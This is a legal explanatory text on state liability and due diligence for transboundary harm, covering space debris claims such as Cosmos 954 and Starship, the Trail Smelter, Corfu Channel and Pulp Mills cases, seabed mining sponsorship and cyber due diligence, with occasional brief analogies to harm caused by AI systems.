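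If the same satellite fell on a house, its software would not matter, because liability for damage on the ground is absolute. When two satellites collide and the wreckage causes damage in a third country, both launching states are absolutely liable to that country. If nobody can establish each state's share of the fault, they split the compensation equally. The Convention has no similar rule for unprovable fault when a state claims for damage to its own satellite.

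### Making a claim

Under the Convention, governments bring claims against other governments. The state whose citizens or property suffered has the first right to claim, then the state where the damage happened, then the state where the victims permanently live. The claimant presents its case through diplomatic channels and need not first try the launching state's courts. Victims may sue in those courts instead, but their government cannot then claim for the same damage. The Convention does not cover damage to the launching state's own citizens, so an American whose house is hit by a rocket launched from Texas can rely only on American law.

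A state has one year to claim compensation, starting from the date of the damage or the identification of the launching state. If it learns of either later, the year runs from then, or from when a reasonably diligent government would have found out. The deadline applies even if the full extent of the damage is unknown, but the claimant can revise its figures afterwards.

If a year of negotiation fails, either side can require a Claims Commission of three members. Each side appoints one, and they jointly choose a chairman. If one side refuses to appoint a member, the chairman sits alone. The Commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which the Commission must publish and the parties must consider in good faith but may reject. A claimant that meets every deadline could wait about two and a half years for a decision.

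### Cosmos 954

The only known claim under the Convention concerned a government satellite. Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had given no warning. Its ambassador said that only insignificant local pollution was possible and offered to send specialists. Canadian officials pressed for details of the reactor, which they received in March and May. Search teams found that all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally.

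The clean-up lasted until October and cost nearly C$14 million. In its statement of claim, which JAXA reproduces in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada asked for C$6,041,174.70. According to the law journal article *After the Fall*, Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway and did not ask for interest.

Canada relied mainly on Article II, but the debris had fallen on largely empty land and destroyed nothing. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use and that this was "damage to property". It also claimed the cost of searching and cleaning up, arguing that it had a duty to limit the harm. In addition, it pleaded Article VII, a general principle of absolute liability for dangerous activities, and a violation of its sovereignty by the mere intrusion of the satellite.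 The sovereignty argument does allege a breach, and Canada could have fallen back on it if its claim under the Convention had failed.

In April 1981, after three rounds of talks, the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada C$3 million, just under half the claim and about a fifth of the total cost. Under the protocol, published in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities* (1981), the payment was "full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the satellite's disintegration. The protocol mentions neither the Convention nor liability. The Soviet Union therefore never accepted that contaminated land is damaged property, or that a victim can recover the cost of looking for debris. But it did pay, and it might not have if Canada had needed to prove carelessness in a secret military programme.

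### Passing the cost to the company

The Convention makes the launching state pay and leaves it to recover the money under its own law. The United States does this through the launch licence. Under Title 51 of the U.S. Code, *National and Commercial Space Programs*, a licensed company must have insurance, or show that it has enough money, to meet claims from third parties. The FAA sets the amount at the "maximum probable loss" from the flight, up to a statutory cap of $500 million. The policy must also protect the government, at no cost to the government. If a foreign state claimed against the United States over a destroyed warehouse, the company's insurer should pay.

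The section on *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* provides for the United States to pay successful claims against the company above the insured sum, up to a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989. That limit is roughly $4 billion at 2026 consumer prices. The company must pay anything beyond it, as well as any loss caused by its own wilful misconduct. The government cover was due to end in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that Congress was extending it to September 2028.

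Officials and companies usually call this second layer indemnification. *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"* (Ground Based Space Matters, 2018) objects to the word because Congress has promised only to vote on the money and might vote no. Companies still like the arrangement, and Congress has renewed it every time since 1988. The uncertainty should not matter to a foreign government, because under the Convention the United States owes the full loss whatever the policy covers and even if Congress refuses the money. The American public would pay much of the cost of a very large accident abroad, but for an ordinary accident the company's share is its insurance premium.

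### Debris from Starship and Falcon 9

Several governments have had reason to use these rules since 2025, mostly because of Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX tests from the Texas coast near the Mexican border.

In January 2025 a Starship exploded, and debris fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, and damaged a car. In May, before another flight was due over the region, the British minister responsible for the territories wrote to the US State Department, ProPublica reported. He asked the US to change the launch site or trajectory or, failing that, to choose a safer time, and to provide more information about precautions. As reported, he did not ask for compensation. The FAA approved the flight the next day, subject to completion of its investigation into a second Starship explosion, and enlarged the hazard area for aircraft.

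That second explosion, in March 2025, sent debris over the Bahamas. The Government of The Bahamas (2025) dealt with SpaceX directly. It passed on the company's assurances that the debris was not toxic and expected its own agencies to observe the clean-up. It noted that the FAA licenses Starship but cited no rule on liability. Smithsonian magazine reported that parts of a Falcon 9, another SpaceX rocket, had come down in Poland in February, but no Polish claim against the United States appears to be on record.

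Mexico has gone furthest. Debris has washed up repeatedly since May 2025 on Playa Bagdad, a turtle-nesting beach just across the border from the launch site. In June 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum said that her government was studying which international laws had been broken so that it could sue, according to NDTV's *Mexico President Threatens To Sue Over Falling Debris From SpaceX Launches* (2025). Mexico did not need to show a breach of law to claim compensation under the Convention. The foreign ministry came closer to the right argument in January 2026, when it told The Washington Post that the 1967 treaty made the United States liable for all damage from its launches.

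In November 2026, after a launch on the 13th brought more debris, the government again treated airspace and debris as separate issues. Sheinbaum asked Washington for talks on the use of Mexican airspace and, if necessary, on moving the launch site. *Mexico Requests Meeting with US to Regulate SpaceX Flights and Airspace Use* (Olvera Torres, 2026) reports that she treated the debris as a question of the company's own liability, for Mexico's environmental prosecutor to investigate. In December Xinhua's *Mexico mulls rules to clean up post-launch debris* (2026) described draft guidelines requiring launch companies to remove their own debris. Researchers at Mexico's Universidad Iberoamericana, quoted by Cuarto Poder, argue that the government should take the matter to the United States under the 1972 Convention and, if talks fail, to a Claims Commission.

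Such a claim would be harder than the term "absolute liability" suggests, because Mexico would still have to prove damage and its cause. The prosecutor collected about 5.9 kilograms of material after the November launch. SpaceX says that what its partners found is "not clearly from SpaceX operations", according to Al Jazeera's *Mexico seeks US talks about suspected SpaceX debris* (2026). The Soviet Union, by contrast, had admitted that the fragments in Canada were its own. Fishermen and a local conservation group blame the launches for lost catches, failed turtle nests and dead dolphins. YAC News' *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (2026) reports that no published study has measured the damage and that the government has withheld its own study, finished in July 2025. Mexico could argue, as Canada did, that debris damages the land it falls on, but scrap metal on a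 beach is much weaker evidence of damage than reactor fuel.

Mexico may already have missed the deadline for part of its case. If officials learned from the study in July 2025 what had landed and whose it was, the one-year period for claiming over that debris ended by July 2026 at the latest. For the November launch, Mexico has until November 2027.

None of these governments is known to have presented a claim under the Convention or to have received any money from the United States. This is largely because the losses were small, and a damaged car does not justify years of diplomacy when the company offers to clean up. The lack of claims is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a rocket killed a hundred people in a foreign city. Another reason for it is that the Convention provides only compensation after damage, whereas Britain asked for a safer route and Mexico for fewer flights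 or a different launch site. A neighbouring state that wants a right to demand precautions beforehand has to rely on the customary duty to prevent transboundary harm.

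## The duty to prevent environmental harm across borders

Under customary law, a state must use due diligence to prevent activities in its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from causing significant damage in other states. Lawyers call this the duty to prevent, or the no-harm rule. It applies to private factories as well as public ones. It protects victims less than the rule on falling space debris does, because a state that took proper care has not breached it. The duty took shape in a handful of disputes, the first over a smelter, a plant that extracts metal from ore, in western Canada.

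### Trail Smelter

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company, a private Canadian firm, smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let three arbitrators decide the rest. The United Nations published their 1938 and 1941 decisions in its series of arbitral awards as *Trail smelter case* (UNRIAA, 1952).

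In 1938 the arbitrators awarded the United States $78,000 for damage to farmland and timber between 1932 and October 1937. They rejected the rest of the claim, finding that the United States had not proved that the fumes harmed livestock or buildings, and that the trade local businesses lost when farmers grew poorer was too remote. They also refused to reimburse the United States for investigating the fumes, because they read "damage" in the treaty as excluding that expense. A government that spends heavily on tracing a foreign AI agent through the government's own computers could meet the same objection.

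The 1941 award in the Trail Smelter arbitration held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international case on air pollution, so they relied mainly on US Supreme Court decisions in interstate disputes, such as Georgia's suit against copper smelters in Tennessee. The rule has authority today because states and courts have since accepted it.

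The tribunal also held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter". Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage in the 1935 treaty, so the arbitrators did not have to decide whether Canadian officials had been careless. The holding is therefore weak support for the view that a state answers for everything a private polluter does. The arbitrators added that, apart from the treaty, Canada had a duty to see that the smelter's conduct conformed to Canada's international obligations, which is closer to a duty to regulate than to automatic responsibility for the smelter's conduct.

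The arbitrators let the smelter keep operating, but under limits. They first ran a three-year experiment, in which scientists tracked the smoke with balloons and aircraft, and then set hourly limits on sulphur emissions that varied with the season, the wind and the turbulence of the air. If a monitor six miles downriver showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the company had to cut emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or stop them completely if turbulence was bad. It also had to send both governments a monthly summary of its operations and admit inspectors from either. The tribunal rejected a United States request for a fixed payment whenever the readings passed a certain level, as an unnecessary burden on the company. Compensation would still be due for any later damage, even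 if the smelter had obeyed every limit, once the two governments had agreed on how to handle claims.

### Corfu Channel

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) developed the duty further in 1949, in the Corfu Channel case. Mines off Albania had damaged two British destroyers on 22 October 1946 and killed more than forty sailors. Britain at first alleged that Albania had laid the mines, but offered no evidence. It then argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them in collusion with Albania, and called a naval officer who said he had seen crews loading mines. The ICJ (1949) found that this evidence fell short of the certainty such a grave charge requires, and it never established who laid the mines.

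Britain won on a narrower argument, that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court refused to presume knowledge merely because Albania controlled the waters, and it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because a state's exclusive control of its territory keeps a foreign victim from collecting direct evidence, the Court let Britain rely on inferences, provided they left no room for reasonable doubt.

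The inference that Albania knew about the minelaying was strong. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. The nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. They also sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there clearly saw and heard it.

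The Court then considered whether Albania could have warned the ships. If the mines were laid the night before the explosions, a general notice to shipping might have been impossible. But a lookout reported the British ships at about one in the afternoon, almost two hours before the first explosion, and Albania did nothing to warn them. The judges held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to the official summary in the ICJ's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). They later fixed compensation at £843,947.

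The duty to warn rested partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers have since applied this principle to pollution and cyber attacks. The obligation depends on what the state knows, and the judges did not settle how hard a state must look for dangers it has not noticed.

### Pulp Mills

The ICJ partly settled this in 2010, in a dispute over a paper pulp mill on the River Uruguay, which forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. A 1975 treaty requires each country to tell a joint commission about works that might affect the river. In 2005, over Argentina's objections, Uruguay authorized the Finnish company Botnia to build the mill at Fray Bentos. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, describes it as one of the largest in the world. It opened in November 2007, while the case was pending.

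The ICJ (2010) explained that due diligence requires a government to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. A state has not exercised due diligence if an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border goes ahead without an assessment of its likely effects. Each state may decide in its own law or permit process what the assessment must contain, taking account of the project's size and likely impact. Monitoring must continue after the project starts operating.

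Argentina won on procedure in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*. According to the ICJ's page on the case, Uruguay had not informed the river commission before it issued the initial permits. The Court treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

Argentina lost its pollution claim because it could not show that Uruguay had been careless. Botnia had compared four sites before choosing Fray Bentos. Argentina wanted a third round of wastewater treatment, but it had no evidence that the mill's technology fell short of the European industry standard. On 9 January 2008 the wastewater contained 13 milligrams per litre of adsorbable organic halogens, a common measure of pollution from pulp mills, when the maximum was 6. The Court still found no breach, because the permit allowed averaging over a year and the Court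 had no convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode.

Argentina also complained that Uruguay held most of the evidence. The ICJ disagreed, since Argentina had gathered plenty of its own data and had access to Uruguay's. A state injured by an AI system would be in a weaker position, because it could not collect its own data from a foreign developer's training and test records. It would have to ask a court to draw inferences as freely as the ICJ did for Britain in Corfu Channel.

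### The Prevention Articles as a procedure

In 2001 the International Law Commission had already turned the duty into a procedure for regulators, in its draft articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities (the Prevention Articles). They are not a treaty. The general duty in them records custom, but details such as the time limits have no binding force of their own. The procedure applies to lawful activities and has five main steps:

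1. The state works out whether an activity carries a risk of significant harm abroad. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. A high probability of significant harm qualifies, and so does a low probability of disaster.
2. It requires the company to obtain authorization before starting. The requirement extends to major changes and to activities that were already under way when the state introduced it.
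3. It bases its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states.
4. If the assessment shows a risk, it notifies the states likely to be affected and sends them the relevant technical information. It then waits up to six months for their reply before deciding.
5. If any of the states asks, they consult on preventive measures. They weigh the risk against the importance of the activity and the cost of prevention.

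If consultations fail, the state of origin may still authorize the activity, but it must take the other states' interests into account. A state that learns of a risky project without being notified can request information and consultations. Once the activity has begun, the states must keep exchanging information, and the state of origin must prepare for emergencies and report any that occur immediately. It may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, but it must still co-operate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. An AI lab's host state would probably use this exception often, because test results can reveal both commercial secrets and dangerous capabilities.

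The Prevention Articles also ask states to inform the public likely to be affected and find out its views. In Pulp Mills, Argentina relied on this provision and other texts to argue that Uruguay had a legal duty to consult people on both sides of the river. The Court found no such duty in any of them, although it accepted that Uruguay had held meetings and a public hearing.

Article 1 limits the Prevention Articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude damage from policies such as monetary policy, which can harm a neighbour's economy without anything physical crossing the border. It also explained that the harm must result from the physical nature of the activity. The Articles cover an arms depot because it might explode, but not because its owner might use the weapons in a war. An AI agent that copies a foreign ministry's files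 therefore falls outside the Articles. If the agent opened the gates of a foreign dam, the damage would be physical, but the developer's state could still argue that it did not result from anything physical about writing software. The customary duty might reach further than the Articles.

### The 2025 climate opinion

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025, in an opinion that the United Nations reproduced as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The opinion is not binding, but it is the Court's fullest account of the duty to prevent environmental harm.

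The Court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, as at Trail, and not a global process to which everyone contributes. It had already recognized, in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, that states must also respect the environment of areas beyond national control. The Court has now added that a risk of significant harm can result from many acts by different states and companies together, even when it is difficult to identify any one state's share. Governments must therefore assess the cumulative effects of the activities they allow, and it is not enough to find that each power station's emissions are trivial on their own.

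Some governments also argued that private companies' emissions are not attributable to the state. The Court answered that attribution is unnecessary because states have a duty to regulate private emitters, and a state that fails to adopt the necessary rules breaches that duty by its own omission. Granting fossil fuel exploration licences or subsidies may also form part of a wrongful failure to act. The Court used the same reasoning in the Bosnian Genocide case and has now applied it to ordinary commerce.

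The Court called the standard of due diligence for climate change "stringent" and required heightened vigilance. It reasoned that the best available science had indisputably established the risk, which was also urgent and affected every state. A claimant could not assume that the same standard applies to a danger that experts still dispute.

To obtain compensation for climate damage, a state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its injury. The Court thought this test flexible enough for climate cases. It did not accept some governments' argument that nobody could prove which state's conduct had caused which damage, or other governments' argument that it should presume causation. The test may be easier to meet than the one Bosnia failed when it sought compensation over Srebrenica, but the Court did not apply it to any actual claim.

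The Court also held that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole. Even a state that has suffered no injury may therefore demand that another stop a breach, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

### What raises or lowers the level of care

The care that due diligence requires varies with the circumstances and can change over time. In the climate opinion, the Court tied it first to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, so a state must do more when harm is more probable or more serious. A small chance of poisoning a city's water may therefore call for more precautions than a near-certainty of killing some fish.

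The standard of due diligence rises for all states when scientists generally recognize that significant harm is highly probable. Under the precautionary approach, a state that ignores plausible signs of danger fails to exercise due diligence, even if the science is incomplete. States must also actively seek the information they need to assess a risk, which goes well beyond the duty in Corfu Channel to act on what they already know. A state that lacked the resources to obtain the information, or to act on it properly, may have a defence.

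The standard also depends on a state's capacity. A state with a strong economy and well-developed institutions must do more than a poor one, and a state's obligations grow as it becomes richer. A poor state must still use the means it has. States should use readily available technology that would reduce the risk, although its cost can affect what is reasonable.

Courts can measure a state's conduct against international standards, even non-binding ones. In Pulp Mills, European industry guidance helped Uruguay's case even though Uruguay is not in Europe. Compliance with a standard is strong evidence of care but not a complete defence. On climate change, the Court said that full, good-faith compliance with the treaties suggests, but does not guarantee, that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties. A state that stays outside those treaties and does not co-operate in an equivalent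 way has to prove that its policies meet those duties.

The complaining state's own conduct may also matter. In the Trail award, reprinted in UNRIAA, the arbitrators discussed a case in which the US Supreme Court refused to stop Illinois from polluting a river that flows into the Mississippi, partly because Missouri, the complaining state, did the same. They also cited a Swiss ruling that a canton need not take more precautions at a shooting range near its boundary than at one in the interior. Neither decision binds an international court, but a government would find it awkward to demand safeguards abroad that it does not require at home.

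### The same accident in two countries

Suppose a private company stores pesticides in a warehouse beside a river. A fire breaks out, and water from the hoses washes the chemicals into the river. Fish die in the country downstream, and a town there cannot use its drinking water for a month. Something similar happened in 1986, when a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine.

In the first version, the host state assessed the warehouse before licensing it and identified contaminated fire water as the main danger. It told the downstream country, adopted its suggestion of a large basin to catch the water, and inspected the site every year. A week before the fire, the manager secretly blocked the basin's inlet to save on repairs. Officials warned the downstream government within an hour of the fire.

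This state has probably not breached its duty. It made proper efforts, and a reasonable inspection programme would not have caught the manager in time, so the downstream country cannot identify anything the officials should have done differently. The victims would have to sue the company, whose conduct is not attributed to the state. The International Law Commission's non-binding 2006 principles recommend that states make prompt compensation available in such cases and hold operators liable without proof of fault.

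In the second version, the warehouse, the fire and the damage are the same, but the host state licensed the site without an assessment and told nobody downstream. Two years before the fire, an inspector reported that there was no basin, and the ministry did nothing. After the fire, officials waited a day before warning anyone.

This state has breached its obligations in several ways. Its failure to assess the risk would have been wrongful even without a fire. In 2015 the ICJ found Costa Rica in breach for building a road along the San Juan River without an impact assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm.

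The downstream country still has to link its losses to particular failures. If a basin of the usual size would have held the water, the country has a good claim for all the damage. If the fire was so large that any basin would have overflowed, the dead fish are probably not compensable, because no reasonable precaution would have saved them. But with a prompt warning the town could have closed its intake before the chemicals arrived, just as the British ships could have changed course, so the host state would owe compensation for the month without water whatever the size of the basin.

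## States that sponsor private seabed mining

Under a treaty, each private seabed mining company has a state that must supervise it, much as in space law. But the state is responsible only for its own carelessness, as under the general duty to prevent in environmental law. An international body also licenses the companies, which does not happen in space or environmental law.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, together with a 1994 agreement that revised its mining rules, governs mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as "the Area". Parts of the Area are strewn with polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and copper. Under the Convention, these are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica administers them. The Authority has exploration contracts with 21 contractors but has not finished its rules for commercial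 mining.

### How sponsorship works

A private company can get a contract only if a state party sponsors it. The company must be a national of that state or be effectively controlled by the state or its nationals. If it is a national of one state and effectively controlled by another, both must sponsor it. A sponsoring state gives the Authority a certificate in which it "assumes responsibility" under the Convention. States can choose which companies to sponsor, if any, whereas in space law a state becomes responsible simply because an activity is a national one.

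In 2008 Nauru, a Pacific island state, sponsored an application from Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). Nauru later argued that a sponsor might owe more than it possessed, whereas a state that allows mining on land generally risks only what it already has. In 2010 it proposed putting the question of what sponsors owe to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which is part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Authority's council replaced Nauru's questions with three more abstract ones.

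ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011) gives the Chamber's unanimous answers. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers use it well outside mining. Within months, *From the Depths* (French, 2011) discussed its wider relevance for environmental law.

### The duty to ensure

Article 139 of the Convention gives sponsoring states the "responsibility to ensure" that mining activities follow the rules. The Chamber read this as an obligation of conduct rather than a guarantee, so a sponsor can meet it even if the company breaks the rules.

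The Chamber gave two main reasons. First, treaties often use "to ensure" as a compromise, because it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every private violation but also unreasonable to rely only on the principle that private conduct is not attributable to the state. Second, the French and Spanish texts use verbs, *veiller à* and *velar*, that suggest watchfulness. The Chamber's reasoning supports Cheng's view of such clauses, and Article 139 lacks the separate acceptance of responsibility that he found in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

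The Chamber borrowed much of its account of due diligence from Pulp Mills. Under that account, seabed mining generally demands more care than exploration, and exploration demands more than the first search for deposits.

The Chamber also held that the duty covers lifting nodules to the surface, draining them and dumping the waste at sea, but not extracting the metal in a plant on land. It reasoned that if draining and dumping fell outside the duty, sponsors would not have to supervise some of the most hazardous steps.

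### What the sponsor owes directly

Sponsors also have duties of their own, which the Chamber called direct obligations. One is to apply the precautionary approach. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a non-binding UN text, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Authority's regulations made this approach binding on sponsors. The Chamber also treated precaution as part of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply.

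The sponsoring state must also ensure that the company submits the required environmental impact assessment with its application. The Chamber held that customary law requires such assessments too, and thought that the reasoning in *Pulp Mills* could extend to areas beyond national jurisdiction.

Sponsors must also assist the Authority and apply the best environmental practices. If a company has not shown that it can pay for emergency measures, the sponsor must either require it to provide a guarantee or help the Authority in some other way. The sponsor must also ensure that victims of pollution can seek compensation in its own legal system.

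Careful supervision excuses a sponsoring state from liability for damage caused by the company's violations, but not from liability for breaching the state's own direct obligations. However, the Chamber acknowledged that most direct obligations are themselves duties to ensure something, so in a real case the parties would probably argue over which kind of obligation applied.

### Why a contract is not enough

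The Chamber ruled that a sponsoring state cannot satisfy the Convention only by signing an agreement in which the company promises to follow the rules, because the Convention requires laws, regulations and administrative measures. Other states could not invoke such an agreement against the sponsor. The parties would also have no duty to publish it, so other states might be unable to check whether the sponsor had met its obligations.

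The sponsor's laws must remain in force throughout the company's contract with the Authority and make the company's obligations enforceable. The sponsor must keep these laws under review, and its environmental rules cannot be weaker than the Authority's. Otherwise, the sponsor can largely choose its own measures, provided they are "reasonably appropriate" within its legal system. ITLOS suggested mechanisms for actively supervising the company and penalties for violations, but did not prescribe a model law.

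A state that relied only on voluntary safety agreements with its AI labs would breach a duty worded like the one on states that sponsor seabed mining, but no treaty imposes such a duty for AI.

### When nobody has to pay

Under the Convention, a sponsoring state owes compensation only if it failed in its duties and the failure caused damage. The claimant must prove the causal link, which the Chamber refused to presume. A state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable.

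Suppose a mining ship's pipe breaks and the spill costs a coastal state $300 million. The company pays $40 million and goes bankrupt. What happens to the other $260 million depends on the sponsor:

- If the sponsor had suitable laws and enforced them, it owes nothing, and the coastal state bears the loss.
- If the sponsor never inspected the ship, but the pipe had a hidden flaw that no inspection would have found, the result is the same. The sponsor has breached its duty, but the breach did not cause the damage.
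- If the sponsor's inspectors had reported a crack in the pipe and officials ignored them, the sponsor should owe the $260 million.

If debris from a private rocket had destroyed $300 million of property in that state, the launching state would owe the full amount no matter how careful it had been.

Several governments had foreseen the first two outcomes and disagreed over whether the sponsor should cover whatever the company cannot pay. The Chamber found that the Convention leaves no room for such residual liability. Customary law could not fill the gap either, because the International Law Commission's work on harm from lawful activities had not produced a rule that makes states pay. The Chamber twice suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund instead. Drafts of the mining rules provide for a compensation fund, but the Authority's council again put off finishing the rules in July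 2026, according to Eco-Business in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

This reading gave Nauru much of what it wanted, because a sponsor can protect itself by passing good laws and enforcing them. A careless sponsor still owes the actual amount of the damage, which could be more than it has.

### Sponsors of convenience

The Convention favours developing countries in several ways, for example by reserving promising areas for them and the Authority. The Chamber had to decide whether a lower standard also applied to them as sponsors. It held that the general rules on responsibility and liability are the same for all sponsoring states.

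The Chamber was more concerned about companies than about poor governments. If poor states had weaker obligations, businesses in rich countries could set up subsidiaries there, acquire local nationality and obtain sponsorship in the hope of lighter regulation. The Chamber called such sponsors states "of convenience", echoing the flags of convenience under which many shipowners register their vessels. It warned that the spread of such states would undermine uniform protection of the sea.

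The Seabed Disputes Chamber allowed one partial exception to its rule that developed and developing sponsors have the same duties. States apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", so less may be required of a sponsor with fewer scientists. The Chamber's position is stricter than the 2025 climate opinion, in which the International Court of Justice let a state's means affect the standard of care generally. The difference is defensible because sponsorship is optional. A state that lacks the staff to supervise a mining company can refuse to sponsor one, but it cannot avoid having factories and power stations.

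Sponsoring states are held to the same standard, but they do not all supervise equally well. The Authority can sign a contract before the sponsor has passed any mining law, so a weak sponsor may go unnoticed for years. The requirement that a controlling state must also sponsor ought to help, but its effect has been limited. NORI's parent, The Metals Company (TMC), is Canadian, yet Nauru is NORI's only sponsor. In practice the Authority has looked to where a company is incorporated rather than where its owners are.

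### Nauru and the American permits

NORI signed its 15-year exploration contract in July 2011. TMC planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025 for permission to start mining, with Nauru's backing, according to PINA's *TMC sets June 2025 for Nauru-backed seafloor mining application* (2024). TMC turned to the United States instead.

The United States has never joined the Convention. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters, and the Trump administration has been speeding up permits. TMC applied through an American subsidiary. AFP reports in Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* that observers saw this as an attempt to sidestep the Authority.

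TMC could soon have its mining permit. On 9 November it said it expected a decision on both the exploration licence and the mining permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Two conservation groups had sued NOAA in September 2026 for certifying the exploration application. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, alleges in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the agency made none of the relevant material public, including studies of the environmental effects. Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that a second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had cleared an early stage of the American process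 by June.

The Authority responded in July 2025, when its council asked for an inquiry into possible breaches by its own contractors, including indirect ones. All 21 contractors replied that nothing put them at risk of non-compliance, but the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission questioned two of them further. It asked NORI whether it had done anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate seabed resources outside the Convention, and whether it had shared exploration data with outsiders. The obvious concern was that NORI's data might support the American application.

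NORI sued the Authority in June 2026, as did TMC's Tongan-sponsored subsidiary. These were the Chamber's first contentious cases. On 18 July, the Chamber let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions (ITLOS, *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority*, 2026). It also observed that a contractor has no title of its own to the minerals and may do only what the Convention, the Authority's rules and its contract permit. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) interprets the orders as preserving the Authority's supervisory role while adding safeguards for companies. Later in July, the Authority's council extended NORI's exploration contract, so one of TMC's subsidiaries keeps a contract under the Convention while TMC seeks an American permit.

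This example involves only one corporate group, and laxer safety rules may not have been its main reason for turning to the United States. The Authority had no mining rules under which it could approve a project, while the United States offered a procedure that could end in a permit. Still, the company went where it expected permission sooner, and an AI lab facing a slow regulator at home might do the same. The Chamber had expected companies to look for weak sponsors among poor countries that had joined the Convention, but TMC found a rich and capable state outside it, where the equal standard does not apply.

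Nauru, since renamed Naoero according to ABC News (*Nauru, the world's 3rd-smallest country, changes its name to Naoero*, 2026), can do little about this. It must supervise NORI and would have to act if NORI passed on data in breach of its contract. But the American applicant is a separate company that Nauru does not sponsor. A corporate group can thus move an activity out of a sponsoring state's reach while the sponsored company remains under that state's supervision.

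Other states have some leverage. Article 137 of the Convention forbids its parties to recognize rights to seabed minerals that a company obtains outside the system, so TMC might struggle to sell or process its nodules in those countries. Under customary law, the United States would still have to assess the project's effects and use due diligence to prevent significant harm to other states. Whether customary law also forbids mining without the Authority's permission is disputed, and the United States has long maintained that it does not.

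## Due diligence in cyber law

Computer networks have no counterpart to the Seabed Authority or the sponsoring state. To hold governments accountable for hackers on their territory, states have turned to the Corfu Channel duty, under which a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. As early as 2000, the UN General Assembly urged states to deny safe havens to people who misuse information technology for crime.

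In a typical case, criminals in one country attack computers in another. The victim's government cannot show that foreign officials ordered the attack, so the rules on attribution do not help, but it still wants the other government to stop the attack. Many governments say international law requires the other government to do so. Several others, including the United States, deny this or are undecided. Even governments that accept the duty generally reject a duty to monitor all their networks for attacks, so the duty they accept requires much less of a state in advance than environmental law does.

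### The Tallinn rules

The most detailed statement of the duty is in *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law by independent experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre, the CCDCOE. It is not binding, but governments and scholars use it widely. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

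CCDCOE's *Due diligence* reproduces an example Austria gave in 2024. Criminal hackers in state A encrypt the files of state B's foreign ministry and demand a ransom. B traces the attack to A's territory but cannot clearly attribute it to A's government. It notifies A, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. In Austria's view, A has breached its due diligence duty.

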